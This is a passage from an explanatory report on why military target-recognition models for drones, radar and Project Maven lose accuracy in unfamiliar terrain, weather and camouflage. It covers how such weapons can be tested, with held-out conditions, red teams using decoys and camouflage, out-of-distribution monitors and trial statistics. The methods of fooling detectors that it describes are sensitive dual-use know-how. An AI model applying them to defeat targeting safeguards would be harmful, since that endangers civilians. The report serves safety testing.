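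Some of these differences could arise because the new images were harder for any detector. To check, Eker and colleagues added real thermal images from the new collections to the training data, which raised the scores to 67.5 and 52.3. Unfamiliarity had therefore lowered the scores by about 17 points on the fourth collection and 27 on the fifth. Artificial thermal images, which the team generated from colour photographs of the new places, recovered a little over half of each loss. An army could use this method only if it had suitable photographs of the area where it expected to fight.

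*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) reports a similar result for aerial photographs from New Zealand and Utah. For all four detector designs compared, detectors trained on New Zealand images scored at least 25.7 points lower in Utah than detectors trained on Utah images. The New Zealand images mostly showed vehicles on city streets, while the Utah images included sand, rock and many off-road vehicles.

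STORE, a project with funding from the European Defence Fund, tested what public models can do without any military training images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of detector on unpublished footage from a French military site and a Norwegian test range. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van. The best detector scored 29.3. For small objects filmed from the air, none reached 10 on a stricter version of the score. These scores probably understate how well the detectors would perform in use, because a box that left out a tank's barrel could count as an error.

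Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the best detector's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered its score on ground-level images from 29.7 to 21.9. Adapting a model to one set of conditions can make it perform worse in another.

### Newer and larger models

The clearest comparison of old and new designs is for landmine detection. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors to find two types of surface-laid mine in images from Italy, then tested them on images from the United States. All 35 did worse on the American images. The table gives six of them, scored with a lenient version of mAP that accepts roughly placed boxes.

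| Detector | Score in Italy | Score in the United States | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 86.5 | 74.6 | 52 |
| YOLOv12 Small | 90.8 | 47.0 | 401 |
| YOLO26 XLarge | 90.2 | 47.7 | 190 |
| RT-DETR XLarge | 78.8 | 18.7 | 110 |
| RF-DETR Base | 84.8 | 60.0 | 26 |
| RF-DETR Large | 88.0 | 79.9 | 22 |

Newer detectors were not reliably better than older ones, and larger versions of the same detector were not consistently better than smaller ones. YOLOv12 Small, from the popular YOLO family of fast detectors, had the best score in Italy, but its score fell by almost half in the United States. Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, did better in the United States than every YOLO model.

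RF-DETR Large lost only 8 points, so a modern detector can handle at least one change of country. But at its chosen cut-off, it found 67.5% of the mines in the American images, down from 80.5% in the Italian ones. It also processed only 22 images per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that a cheap drone could not carry.

*LiG-DETR* (2026) compared detectors on drone images in conditions including dusk, fog, night and rain. On a stricter score, RF-DETR Large averaged 24.1 and the paper's new detector, also called LiG-DETR, averaged 29.1. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the landmine scores, because the drone images contain many tiny objects that are hard to find in any weather. But they show that newer designs are still making progress, and that a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another.

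Specialised training has not solved the problem for radar either. Shaya compared SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. On the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and the other network 22.8%. SARATR-X did better than the other network when Shaya removed the vehicle from familiar scenes, which suggests that it relied more on the background. In an earlier benchmark, the SARATR-X design scored higher, at 19.5% against 16.5%. Small differences in training can therefore decide which design does better, though all these scores are too low to be useful for targeting.

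In the STORE tests, larger detectors (those with more adjustable numbers) generally scored higher. On this evidence, newer and larger models have narrowed the gap in some tests but not closed it. Neither Shaya nor Lekhak and colleagues tested the largest general-purpose AI models, which might do better on a headquarters computer but are far too big for a small drone.

The landmine study also shows how a mistake in the data can look like a failure of the model. In the original dataset, the labels for the two mine types were swapped in the American images. Correcting them raised one group of detectors' average score on those images by about 25 points. Readers who see a dramatic result about a weapon should therefore find out whether anyone checked the labels, and who did.

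### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can also change conditions deliberately, for example by camouflaging its vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It scored 86.6 on other uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones.

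The type of camouflage made a large difference. The detector scored 54.1 on vehicles covered in foliage and 60.4 on vehicles under netting, both of which break up the outline. It scored 75.4 on vehicles with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface texture but leaves much of the shape visible. The 75.4 figure comes from only four types of vehicle.

Training on altered images can recover some of the lost performance. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs, which raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without reducing performance on uncamouflaged ones. Covering parts of the training images with black bars raised the score to 62.6, which means that much of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

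The experiment probably understates how well camouflage works against a drone. Most of the photographs were close-ups from ground level, in which the vehicle was still easy to see, and the detector mainly confused one type of vehicle with another. From 100 metres up, a net might hide the vehicle completely. The crews who camouflaged the vehicles also had no chance to learn what fooled this detector and adjust.

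Stein and colleagues did not test decoys, which make a model flag false targets, whereas camouflage makes it miss real ones. An army that tries to find more hidden tanks by lowering its drone's cut-off for flagging a target will also make the drone easier to fool with decoys. The closest public evidence on decoys comes from the early months of the war in Ukraine, when American software could not tell working tanks from ones that had lost their turrets. The journalist Katrina Manson described this failure to The Wire China in 2026 but gave no error rate.

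### A model that was wrong and confident

In the best-known military example, from 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Developers then switched to a different sensor, and the program had to find several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

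Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should continue such research. The account omits the number of images, the type of model and its exact accuracy before the change. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell which of them made the model less accurate. Civilian research has a similar problem. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that researchers cannot use existing collections of aerial images to separate the causes of a detector's failures.

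The false confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy. The armour-hunting drone attacks any object that scores above 0.9, and this cut-off protects civilians only if the model gives low scores to unfamiliar objects. If the model behaves like the Air Force program, many of its mistakes will score above 0.9.

Shaya found one way a model can give a definite wrong answer. In a further test, the training images showed 30 vehicle types at a given angle and the other 10 only at other angles. An army's image library could easily have gaps like this, since it will hold more pictures of some vehicles than of others. When the nearest training images of the 10 missing types were 45 degrees away, the network classified only 9% of the test images of those types correctly. It did better, at 22.4%, when it had no training images of any type at the test angle. It assigned 89.5% of the images of missing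 types to one of the 30 types it had learned at that angle. Shaya suggests that the network treated the angle itself as a clue to the type of vehicle.

All 40 types in that test were civilian, so the test does not show how often a network would mistake a bus for a tank. As a simple precaution, Shaya proposes that the system compare the angle of each new image with the angles in its library and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. A drone that has lost its radio link could not send the image to an analyst, but it could call off the attack.

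### Project Maven's early figures

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video, and its software later became the basis of the Maven Smart System. That December, the team sent its first recognition model to the Middle East. A week into combat trials, the model could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One.

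Later versions did badly outside the desert. Manson, who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models performed poorly on tanks and in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the models. Scores recovered, but this took time, which a commander may not have in the first days of a war.

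Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's models did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, according to figures published by Bloomberg and repeated by the Kyiv Independent. The figures don't show how often the soldiers or the models mistook something else for a tank. They also seem to conflict with Manson's account that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. Both could be true if the soldiers' test came later or covered a narrower task.

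The team reasonably objected to such comparisons because software can search far more territory than people can and pass what it finds to an analyst for checking. A model that identifies 60% of tanks across a whole region may be more useful to an analyst than a person who identifies 84% of them in one valley. This argument doesn't apply to a drone that attacks on its own. The suppliers have since retrained the models, so all these scores are out of date and can't show how well the software performed in Iran in 2026.

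### Drones in Ukraine and boats in the Pacific

Public evidence on AI-guided drones in Ukraine is much weaker. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Because he has a commercial interest in the technology, his admission about camouflage is more believable than his claim of success. He gave no hit rate in that remark and did not say what the drones do when targets are hidden.

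TNO has published measurements on images from the war, though not from a weapon. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf model to sort 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos into groups such as military trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time for the first video, 45% for the second and 88% for the third. An average over the three would have hidden the poor result for the second. The researchers attribute the difference to video quality. They had already cropped each picture around a vehicle, so the test did not measure whether the model could find a vehicle in a field or recognise that a field was empty.

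Nearly all public information about American trials of naval drones comes from Manson. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, she described Goalkeeper, an aerial drone that can take off from a ship, and Whiplash, a project to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons. She said automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones".

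Developers had adapted Maven's models for the drones and trained them on a large collection of images of Chinese ships. In a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025, the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says the wider effort then partly "fell flat" because the models arrived late, officials quarrelled and the software was hard to fit onto many kinds of drone. She also told The Wire China that accuracy was still below what anyone wanted, despite the huge amount of data, and that a single drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera.

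Manson gave no success rates, false-alarm rates or number of trials for these systems, and both interviews rest on one person's reporting. She also described how planners might use an imperfect model in a war over Taiwan. They could mark out a box of sea, give commercial ships time to leave and treat everything left inside as hostile, even if the software could not tell one ship from another. This would rely on a behavioural limit on where the weapon may attack instead of a test of whether it can recognise targets. It would be safe for civilians only if every civilian boat received the warning and was able to leave.

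Outsiders can't check most of this because militaries keep most combat data secret. Lawfare's review of Manson's book found it "hard to fathom" how she had obtained so much information about Maven. Manufacturers can publish only their successes, and academics have a reason to choose changes large enough to produce a striking result. The public therefore can't tell whether the models in today's weapons would lose 8 points in a new country, as RF-DETR Large did, or 74, as Shaya's radar network did. None of the military figures here includes a false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles, the number that matters most to people who share a road with the armour-hunting drone's targets.

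## How can a weapon be tested for conditions its model has not seen?

Testers can't try a weapon in every condition it might meet. They can withhold some conditions from the developers, measure how well the model performs in them, and prohibit the weapon's use in conditions where it performs badly. Official American guidance describes most of these steps but leaves each programme to set its own pass mark.

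### Listing the conditions

The testers begin with the drone's operating envelope, which should name the factors that vary and the values each can take. "European terrain in all weathers" would be almost useless, because two officers could disagree about whether a particular valley was inside it. Suppose the Army wants the armour-hunting drone to work in forest, farmland and towns, by day and by night, in summer and in winter. Three terrains, two light levels and two seasons make 12 conditions.

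A real list would be much longer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as sun angle, snow, vegetation, wildlife, pedestrians and the enemy's possible actions, and estimates that the combinations could easily number billions or trillions. Just 20 factors with three values each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

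People also leave things off lists, and few would have thought of the drop of sea spray that, on Manson's account, could interrupt tracking on a naval drone. One remedy is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that works backwards from accidents. Engineers list the losses they want to avoid, map what controls each part of the system, and ask how a command could do harm if it came too early, too late or not at all. The guidebook describes a team that did this before test flights of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the mandatory safety reviews were over, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some of the issues concerned handovers between the software and a human, and no collection of test images would have revealed them.

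### Holding out whole conditions

Developers normally set aside some of their images for testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives 10% to 30% as typical, and advises testers to check that these images are statistically similar to the rest. Such images are useful for detecting whether a model has merely memorised its examples, but they are a poor test of how it will perform somewhere new. If a camera films tanks in one muddy field and the developers reserve every fifth frame, a model that relies on the mud to recognise tanks will still pass.

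Testers can instead hold out whole conditions. For example, they could give the developers no images of farmland on winter nights, then test the model in those conditions. SERC (2020), a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, described a model that learned to find aircraft in about 22,000 images from Southern California. Its performance dropped significantly on about 10,000 images from Northern California. Testing it on a random sample of the southern images would not have revealed this drop.

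Developers with images from 12 conditions can train 12 versions of the model, leaving out a different condition each time, and test each version on the condition it missed. This measures how well their training method prepares a model for conditions it has not seen. But they will want to train the final model on all their images, so independent testers need images from conditions the developers never had.

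The Pentagon's rules for operational tests partly address this. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that testers withhold from the developers. The set must include examples unlike the training data, to show whether the system can handle changing conditions. The manual doesn't specify how many such examples are needed or how different they must be, so a programme could arguably comply by adding a few foggy photographs. The manual also excludes generative AI, and the guidebook on autonomous systems excludes software that only advises people, so neither covers a language model that recommends courses of action to a commander.

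Testers can measure how new a condition is. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *combinatorial coverage* as the share of valid combinations of values that a dataset contains. The drone's 12 conditions contain 16 possible pairs of values: six of terrain and light, six of terrain and season, and four of light and season. If the training images include every pair except a town in winter, they cover 15 of the 16. Testing in a town in winter then shows whether the model can combine things it has learned separately. Testing in a desert, which appears nowhere in the training images, is harder, and its result should be reported separately.

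Good coverage doesn't guarantee good performance. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, found that skewed training data could raise or lower a model's performance, and that adding more data might not undo the effect. Testers can use coverage to decide where to look for problems, but they still have to run the model to find out whether there are any.

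A held-out set also becomes less useful with repeated use. Once developers have seen which images their model failed on and adjusted it, those images no longer test how the model handles unseen conditions. Testers can slow this down by reporting scores without releasing the images, but eventually they will have to collect new ones.

### The worst condition as well as the average

Suppose the drone's false-alarm rate is 0.1% in 11 of the 12 conditions and 5% in the other, towns on winter nights. The average is about 0.5%, which would satisfy a limit of 1%. But an army fighting for a town in January would have a weapon that flags one civilian vehicle in 20 at night. A developer could also lower the average without changing the model, by adding easy conditions to the list.

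The guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends assessing average and worst-case performance separately, because the errors of trained models often follow no predictable statistical pattern. The distinction also matters militarily, because machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time, as IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, warns. Tired human crews make different mistakes from one another, but a thousand drones with the same model could all attack the same kind of tractor on the same night.

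If testers run only a few trials in each condition, the worst of the 12 results will look bad partly through bad luck, so they should run more. They should also report the worst miss rate separately from the worst false-alarm rate, since the two may occur in different conditions.

### Cutting 6,561 conditions to 27

Twelve conditions are manageable, but the number grows quickly as factors are added. Suppose the testers vary eight factors (terrain, light, season, weather, camouflage, viewing angle, civilian traffic and number of decoys), with three levels each. That makes 3⁸, or 6,561 conditions, which would take six years to test at three a day.

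Testers choose a sample of conditions that lets them separate the effects of factors such as fog and terrain, an approach called *design of experiments*. They might find, for example, that fog doubles the miss rate in every terrain they test, and then estimate the miss rate in foggy towns without flying there. This works well for artillery, whose range changes smoothly with the angle of the barrel. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that such methods tend to overestimate how predictable trained models are, because they assume that performance also changes smoothly between the tested points. A model can work at 100 and 200 metres but fail at 150. No theory predicts where such failures will occur, whereas engineers can predict that an aircraft will behave oddly near the speed of sound.

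*Pairwise testing* ensures that every pair of levels from different factors occurs together in at least one test, but it gives no estimate for untested conditions. For the eight factors, 27 tests are enough. Testers number each factor's levels 0, 1 and 2, and run all 27 combinations of terrain, light and season. They set each of the other factors by a fixed sum. For instance, the camouflage level could be the terrain number plus the light number, minus 3 if the total is above 2. With suitable sums for the remaining four factors, every pair appears exactly three times. If testers need each pair only once, they can use a *covering array*. According to NIST (2019), the US standards institute, a covering array is never larger than a balanced design of this kind.

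Using fewer tests leaves some combinations of three factors untested. If the terrains are numbered forest 0, farmland 1 and town 2, the light levels day 0, dusk 1 and night 2, and the camouflage none 0, netting 1 and foliage 2, then farmland at dusk always comes with foliage. The tests include netting in farmland (by day) and netting at dusk (in forest), but never netting in farmland at dusk. Of the 27 combinations of terrain, light and camouflage, 18 are missing. A larger set of 81 tests, still only about 1% of the 6,561 conditions, can cover every combination of any three factors.

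The case for such small samples comes from ordinary software. In one web server, a single value, such as a file name that was too long, caused about 40% of failures, and a pair of values caused another 30%, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. Almost 90% involved values of three or fewer parameters. Programmers write software as separate instructions, and a bug is usually in one of them and triggered by one or two particular values. A neural network mixes all its inputs together, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on so few. Testers also have to divide continuous factors into levels, and a level such as "dusk" covers everything from a low sun to near darkness. Pairwise coverage is best treated as the minimum for a weapon, with three-way coverage for the factors most likely to interact, such as terrain, light and camouflage.

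The number of vehicles matters as well as the number of conditions. The guidebook uses the word "giraffing" for when models report giraffes in pictures without any, because their training images contained too many. A drone trained mostly on images of tanks could similarly report tanks that aren't there, so testers need plenty of tractors, buses and empty fields in every condition.

### From the simulator to the range

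A simulator can run far more conditions than a real drone can fly. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends starting with a small part of the system, such as the camera and the model that detects targets, and running large batches of cheap simulated tests. Testers learn where the model nearly always succeeds, where it nearly always fails, and where the result is uncertain. They use most of their expensive live flights to test the uncertain conditions. When a live result contradicts the simulator, they look for the flaw in the simulator, fix it and run the batch again.

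This is sensible, but it relies on the simulator to identify the easy conditions. Those conditions then receive few live flights, so a mistake in identifying them could go unnoticed. The testers should reserve some live flights for conditions picked at random, including ones the simulator rates as easy.

Simulators are least trustworthy when a model relies on details the simulator's programmers don't know it uses, such as the grain of a camera's image or the way mud reflects heat, because they will leave those details out. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, met a version of this problem with software for aerial dogfights. The software easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the developers put it into a real aircraft with a test pilot on board, the pilots kept switching it off because of the novel manoeuvres that had looked promising on screen. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New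 American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told the story at an event reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The software may have flown well by its own measure, but the simulator had not shown that pilots wouldn't tolerate the way it flew.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), the CNAS study Wallin was launching of how the Pentagon tests AI and autonomous systems, recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly with shared models of enemy threats, so that each programme doesn't build its own. CNAS (2024) had called for test plans to state when and how far testers would rely on simulation, and how they would validate it. A common simulator would take less work to check and would make results easier to compare. But every developer could then tune its model to the same simulator, and every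 weapon would inherit the same blind spots. Testers could reduce this risk by withholding some simulated scenes from developers.

The study also recommends that operators work with developers from early on and that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Its main recommendations would make testing better organised, but they set no error limits, so somebody else would still have to decide what counts as passing.

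Between the simulator and live attacks, testers can fly the drone's camera and model on a cheap, reusable aircraft with no warhead. The guidebook describes such stand-ins, ranging from a foam hobby aircraft to a modified fighter. For the armour-hunting drone, the stand-in would circle over roads and record every vehicle the model would have attacked. Finally, the complete weapon has to find and hit real vehicles on a range while testers jam its link.

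### A team that plays the enemy

In the tests so far, the tanks have stayed where the testers put them. A separate team should now try to fool the drone. The team gets a few weeks and a supply of nets, paint, foliage and inflatable decoys, and it learns the result of each flight before preparing for the next. Some members should try to hide tanks, and others should try to make the drone attack a bus or an empty barn. The DoD manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include "counter-AI techniques", among them *evasion*, in which an enemy alters the model's input, and *data poisoning*, in which it tampers with the training data.

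A search program can do some of this work by changing a simulated scene slightly, keeping any change that makes the model less accurate, and repeating the process until the model fails. It can find weaknesses between the planned test points. But it can only use the changes its programmers gave it, so it may miss things that real crews do, such as hanging washing over a tank's gun.

Testers should record how long the enemy team needed to find a trick that worked, what resources it took, and whether it still worked on another day and in another place. A pass or fail alone is less useful, because a determined team with enough time will almost certainly find something. A trick that needs only a bucket of mud is much more alarming than one that needs a laboratory and three months of work.

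Real enemies will think of things that the team did not. The guidebook on autonomous systems warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may be wrong, and recommends continued monitoring and further enemy-team tests after the weapon enters service. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has suggested training people in combat units to test AI themselves, since a central test facility would be too slow in wartime. A unit at the front would see new enemy tricks first, but it would also be under the most pressure to declare the drone fit for use.

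### When the drone sees something unfamiliar

No test programme can remove every gap, so engineers can also give the drone a monitor that recognises unfamiliar input, a technique called *out-of-distribution detection*. One common method uses a long list of numbers that the network produces partway through processing an image, which summarises the image's features. Engineers record these lists for the training images and work out where each type of vehicle usually falls. In flight, the monitor measures the distance between a new object's list and the nearest known group. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the drone holds fire or, if it still has a link, asks a human.

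The guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests other checks, such as testing whether a tiny change to the input changes the output. Shaya's check on viewing angles is similar. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes using combinatorial methods to recognise when a system is leaving its operating envelope.

The monitor also makes errors. A strict cut-off makes the drone ignore real tanks, and a loose one lets unfamiliar objects through. Researchers often report the share of unfamiliar images that get past a monitor set to accept 95% of familiar ones. That share depends heavily on what they count as unfamiliar. A monitor that rejects every photograph of a sofa may still accept a combine harvester. Neither the guidebook nor the military trials described earlier give error rates for monitors, so a buyer has no public figure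 to apply to the armour-hunting drone. The Army would have to measure the error rates using civilian vehicles that the monitor's designers had never seen.

The monitor is also likely to do worst on the most dangerous mistakes. Suppose the drone passes 1,000 civilian vehicles of unfamiliar types, and its model would wrongly flag 100 of them as armoured. If the monitor catches 80% of unfamiliar vehicles, and its errors are independent of the model's, the drone will attack 20 of those 100. But the errors are not independent, because the model and the monitor use the same list of numbers. When a tractor's numbers resemble a tank's, the model mistakes it for a tank and the monitor classes it as familiar. If the monitor therefore catches only 40% of the 100 vehicles, the drone will attack 60. A monitor with a different sensor, such as a thermal camera, should share fewer of the model's errors,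 though it adds weight and cost.

In a new country, where nearly everything differs from the training data, a strict monitor will make the drone hold fire most of the time. This protects civilians, but a commander who is losing tanks may order technicians to loosen the cut-off. The drone can't ask a human to decide if the enemy has jammed the link.

The guidebook on autonomous systems would accept weaker evidence for certification when a weapon carries a validated monitor that can stop unsafe actions. This makes sense for a monitor that keeps the drone inside its search box, because a navigation check doesn't depend on recognising anything. It would be a mistake for a monitor that looks for unfamiliar vehicles, unless the validation included held-out conditions. Otherwise the Army would be relaxing its tests of one model because of a second model that nobody had tested in those conditions.

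### Scarce tanks and crowded ranges

An army can rarely obtain its enemy's newest tank for testing, but it can use captured vehicles, mock-ups, photographs from allies and synthetic images. Synthetic images helped with training in the TNO experiments, but they are riskier as test material. According to the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, a model trained on synthetic data will work in the real world only if the synthetic and real data share the patterns the model relies on, and usually nobody knows in advance which patterns those are. Testers can compare the statistics of real and synthetic images, but the images may match on the features testers measure and still differ on the ones the model uses.

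The shortage of enemy tanks makes it hard to measure how often the drone misses them, but testers can hire tractors, buses and lorries to measure how often it wrongly flags civilian vehicles. Secrecy and scarcity therefore do little to justify the lack of false-alarm rates in public accounts of military AI.

Ranges are harder to replace, since a live warhead needs a large empty area, and a range in Arizona can't be used for tests in snow. But most recognition tests don't need a warhead. A stand-in aircraft can fly over farmland with the owner's permission, and allied countries have forests and winter conditions to test in. CNAS also argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety policies to uncrewed systems, whose failure poses different risks to human life than the crash of a piloted aircraft. For a small drone without explosives, lighter rules would probably allow more tests at little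 risk. People on the ground would still need protection, and the lighter rules should not apply to a drone with a live warhead.

Wallin worries about the opposite danger, that the Pentagon will get "bogged down in process" by treating an AI tool for personnel records like a weapon. He is right that the two need different tests. Software that can kill people justifies a full programme of held-out conditions and enemy teams, which would be excessive for a personnel tool.

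### Wording a rule so that a pass means something

A rule that says "the system shall perform reliably in realistic conditions" leaves the developer to choose the conditions. A stronger rule for the armour-hunting drone could contain these clauses:

1. The developer lists every factor and value for which it wants approval. The drone may not attack outside that list.
2. Testers who answer to neither the developer nor the office buying the drone choose the test conditions. These cover every pair of listed values, and every combination of terrain, light and camouflage. The developer has had no data from a stated share of them.
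3. In each condition, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles stay below stated limits, with stated statistical confidence. A good result in one condition cannot make up for a bad result in another.
4. A failure in simulation counts against the drone until a live test shows that the simulator was wrong. A success in simulation is never enough for approval.
5. An enemy team has a stated time and budget to defeat the drone, and the report describes every method that worked.
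6. The testers include the monitor in all these trials. If it makes the drone ignore a real tank, that counts as a miss.

The last clause prevents a developer from passing with a drone that refuses every difficult target. The third clause will be the least popular, because failure in one condition could end an expensive programme. If the drone fails only in towns on winter nights, however, the authority can remove that condition from the envelope and approve the rest.

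The drone must then be able to tell when it is in the forbidden condition. It can do much of this without recognising any vehicles, since a clock gives the season and the hour and a map shows where the towns are, but it needs a sensor to detect fog. It may have no way to detect a new kind of enemy disguise, so the authority would need reports from the front and the power to withdraw its approval.

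## How many trials does it take to prove a reliability threshold?

To show that the armour-hunting drone wrongly flags fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles, testers need 299 trials in which it makes no mistakes. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995. Both figures are for a single condition, such as farmland on a summer day. An army could afford tests on this scale. It is harder to make sure that the trials are as informative as the formula assumes, and to decide what the limit should be.

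### A run without mistakes

Count one pass over one civilian vehicle as a trial and a false alarm as a failure. If the drone's true false-alarm rate is p, its chance of getting one vehicle right is 1 − p, and its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a run so long that a drone exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

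For p = 0.01, n is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which the testers round up to 299. When p is small, n is close to 3 / p, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials. The last column of the table shows n multiplied by 12, the number of test conditions for the drone.

| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Trials without a failure, one condition | All 12 conditions |
|---|---|---|
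| 5% | 59 | 708 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 |

The testers can't save money by spreading 299 trials over all 12 conditions. Each condition would get only about 25 trials, and 25 trials without a failure in towns on winter nights would show only that the failure rate there is below about 11%.

"95% confidence" means that a drone with a true failure rate of 1% or more would get through 299 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold, because that also depends on how many of the drones submitted for testing are bad. A developer who kept submitting slightly different versions of a bad model would probably get one through by the 14th attempt, so a rule has to count the attempts.

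Suppose the drone flags a tractor on trial 200. The testers can't excuse the mistake and stop at 299 trials as planned. To allow one failure, they have to say so beforehand and use a longer run. The chance of at most one failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the failure rate. With p at the 1% limit, this falls below 5% at 473 trials. Allowing two failures takes 628 trials, and three takes 773.

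The longer runs are often worthwhile because a zero-failure test also rejects good drones. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.1%, one-tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of passing 299 trials, but only a 3% chance of passing in all 12 conditions. Allowing three failures in 773 trials raises the chance of passing in all 12 to 91%, but the testers need 9,276 vehicles instead of 3,588.

If the authority drops the conditions that the drone fails and approves the rest, it risks approving conditions that the drone passed by luck. A drone that was exactly at the limit in all 12 conditions would have a 46% chance of passing at least one by luck. Raising the confidence to 99% would cut this chance to about 11%, but would require 459 clean trials per condition.

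### A model that is 98% accurate

Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles on the roads behind a front line, and 20 of them are military. A model finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the 980 civilian ones. It therefore makes 19 correct identifications and about 20 false ones. A drone that attacked everything the model flagged would hit slightly more civilian vehicles than military ones.

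The model classifies 97.9% of the vehicles correctly, because most are civilian and it ignores nearly all of those. A model that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

On a test range with 500 tanks and 500 tractors, the same model would flag 475 tanks and 10 tractors, so 98% of the vehicles it flagged would be military, compared with 49% on the road. The error rates are identical, but the equal numbers of tanks and tractors make the model's flags look more reliable than they would be in real traffic.

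If conditions change and the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, the model flags 98 civilian vehicles along with the 19 military ones. About 84% of the vehicles it flags are then civilian, though its overall accuracy is still 90%. The change in conditions would probably lower the detection rate too. At 60%, the figure Bloomberg published for Maven's models on tanks, the drone would find 12 military vehicles and flag the same 98 civilian ones.

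The calculation can also start from an acceptable share of mistakes and give the highest allowable false-alarm rate. For 19 out of 20 flagged vehicles to be military on these roads, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.1%, and showing this takes 2,995 trials without a false alarm in each condition. For 99 out of 100, the rate can be at most about 0.02%, which takes roughly 15,300 such trials in each condition.

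### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers hire ten tractors and fly over each one 30 times. If the model's output depends only on the tractor, the 300 passes count as only 10 trials, and 10 clean trials show only that the rate is below 26%. In practice the light and the angle vary a little between passes, so the 300 passes count as somewhere between 10 and 300 independent trials.

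Treating related trials as independent can make a reliability assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to get through a long test without failing. Salako and Zhao (2022) found this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, using a nuclear power plant's protection system as their example.

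In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the lowest confidence that a cautious assessor could justify with some doubt about whether the trials were independent. This confidence rose at first as failure-free trials accumulated, then fell, because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests cover only easy conditions. After a few hundred failure-free passes over one farm, the drone's testers should therefore move to another farm.

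The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. This is a problem for weapon testers, who deliberately look for hard conditions. Testing in those conditions finds more faults, but the failure rate measured there isn't the one that troops will see.

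Testers can deal with this by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results by expected use. The drone that did badly only in towns on winter nights had an average false-alarm rate of 0.5% with equal weights, but the average is 2.1% if 40% of its flights are in that condition. The weights depend on a forecast of wartime conditions, which the enemy can change. For example, opposing troops will use a rare disguise more often once they learn that it works.

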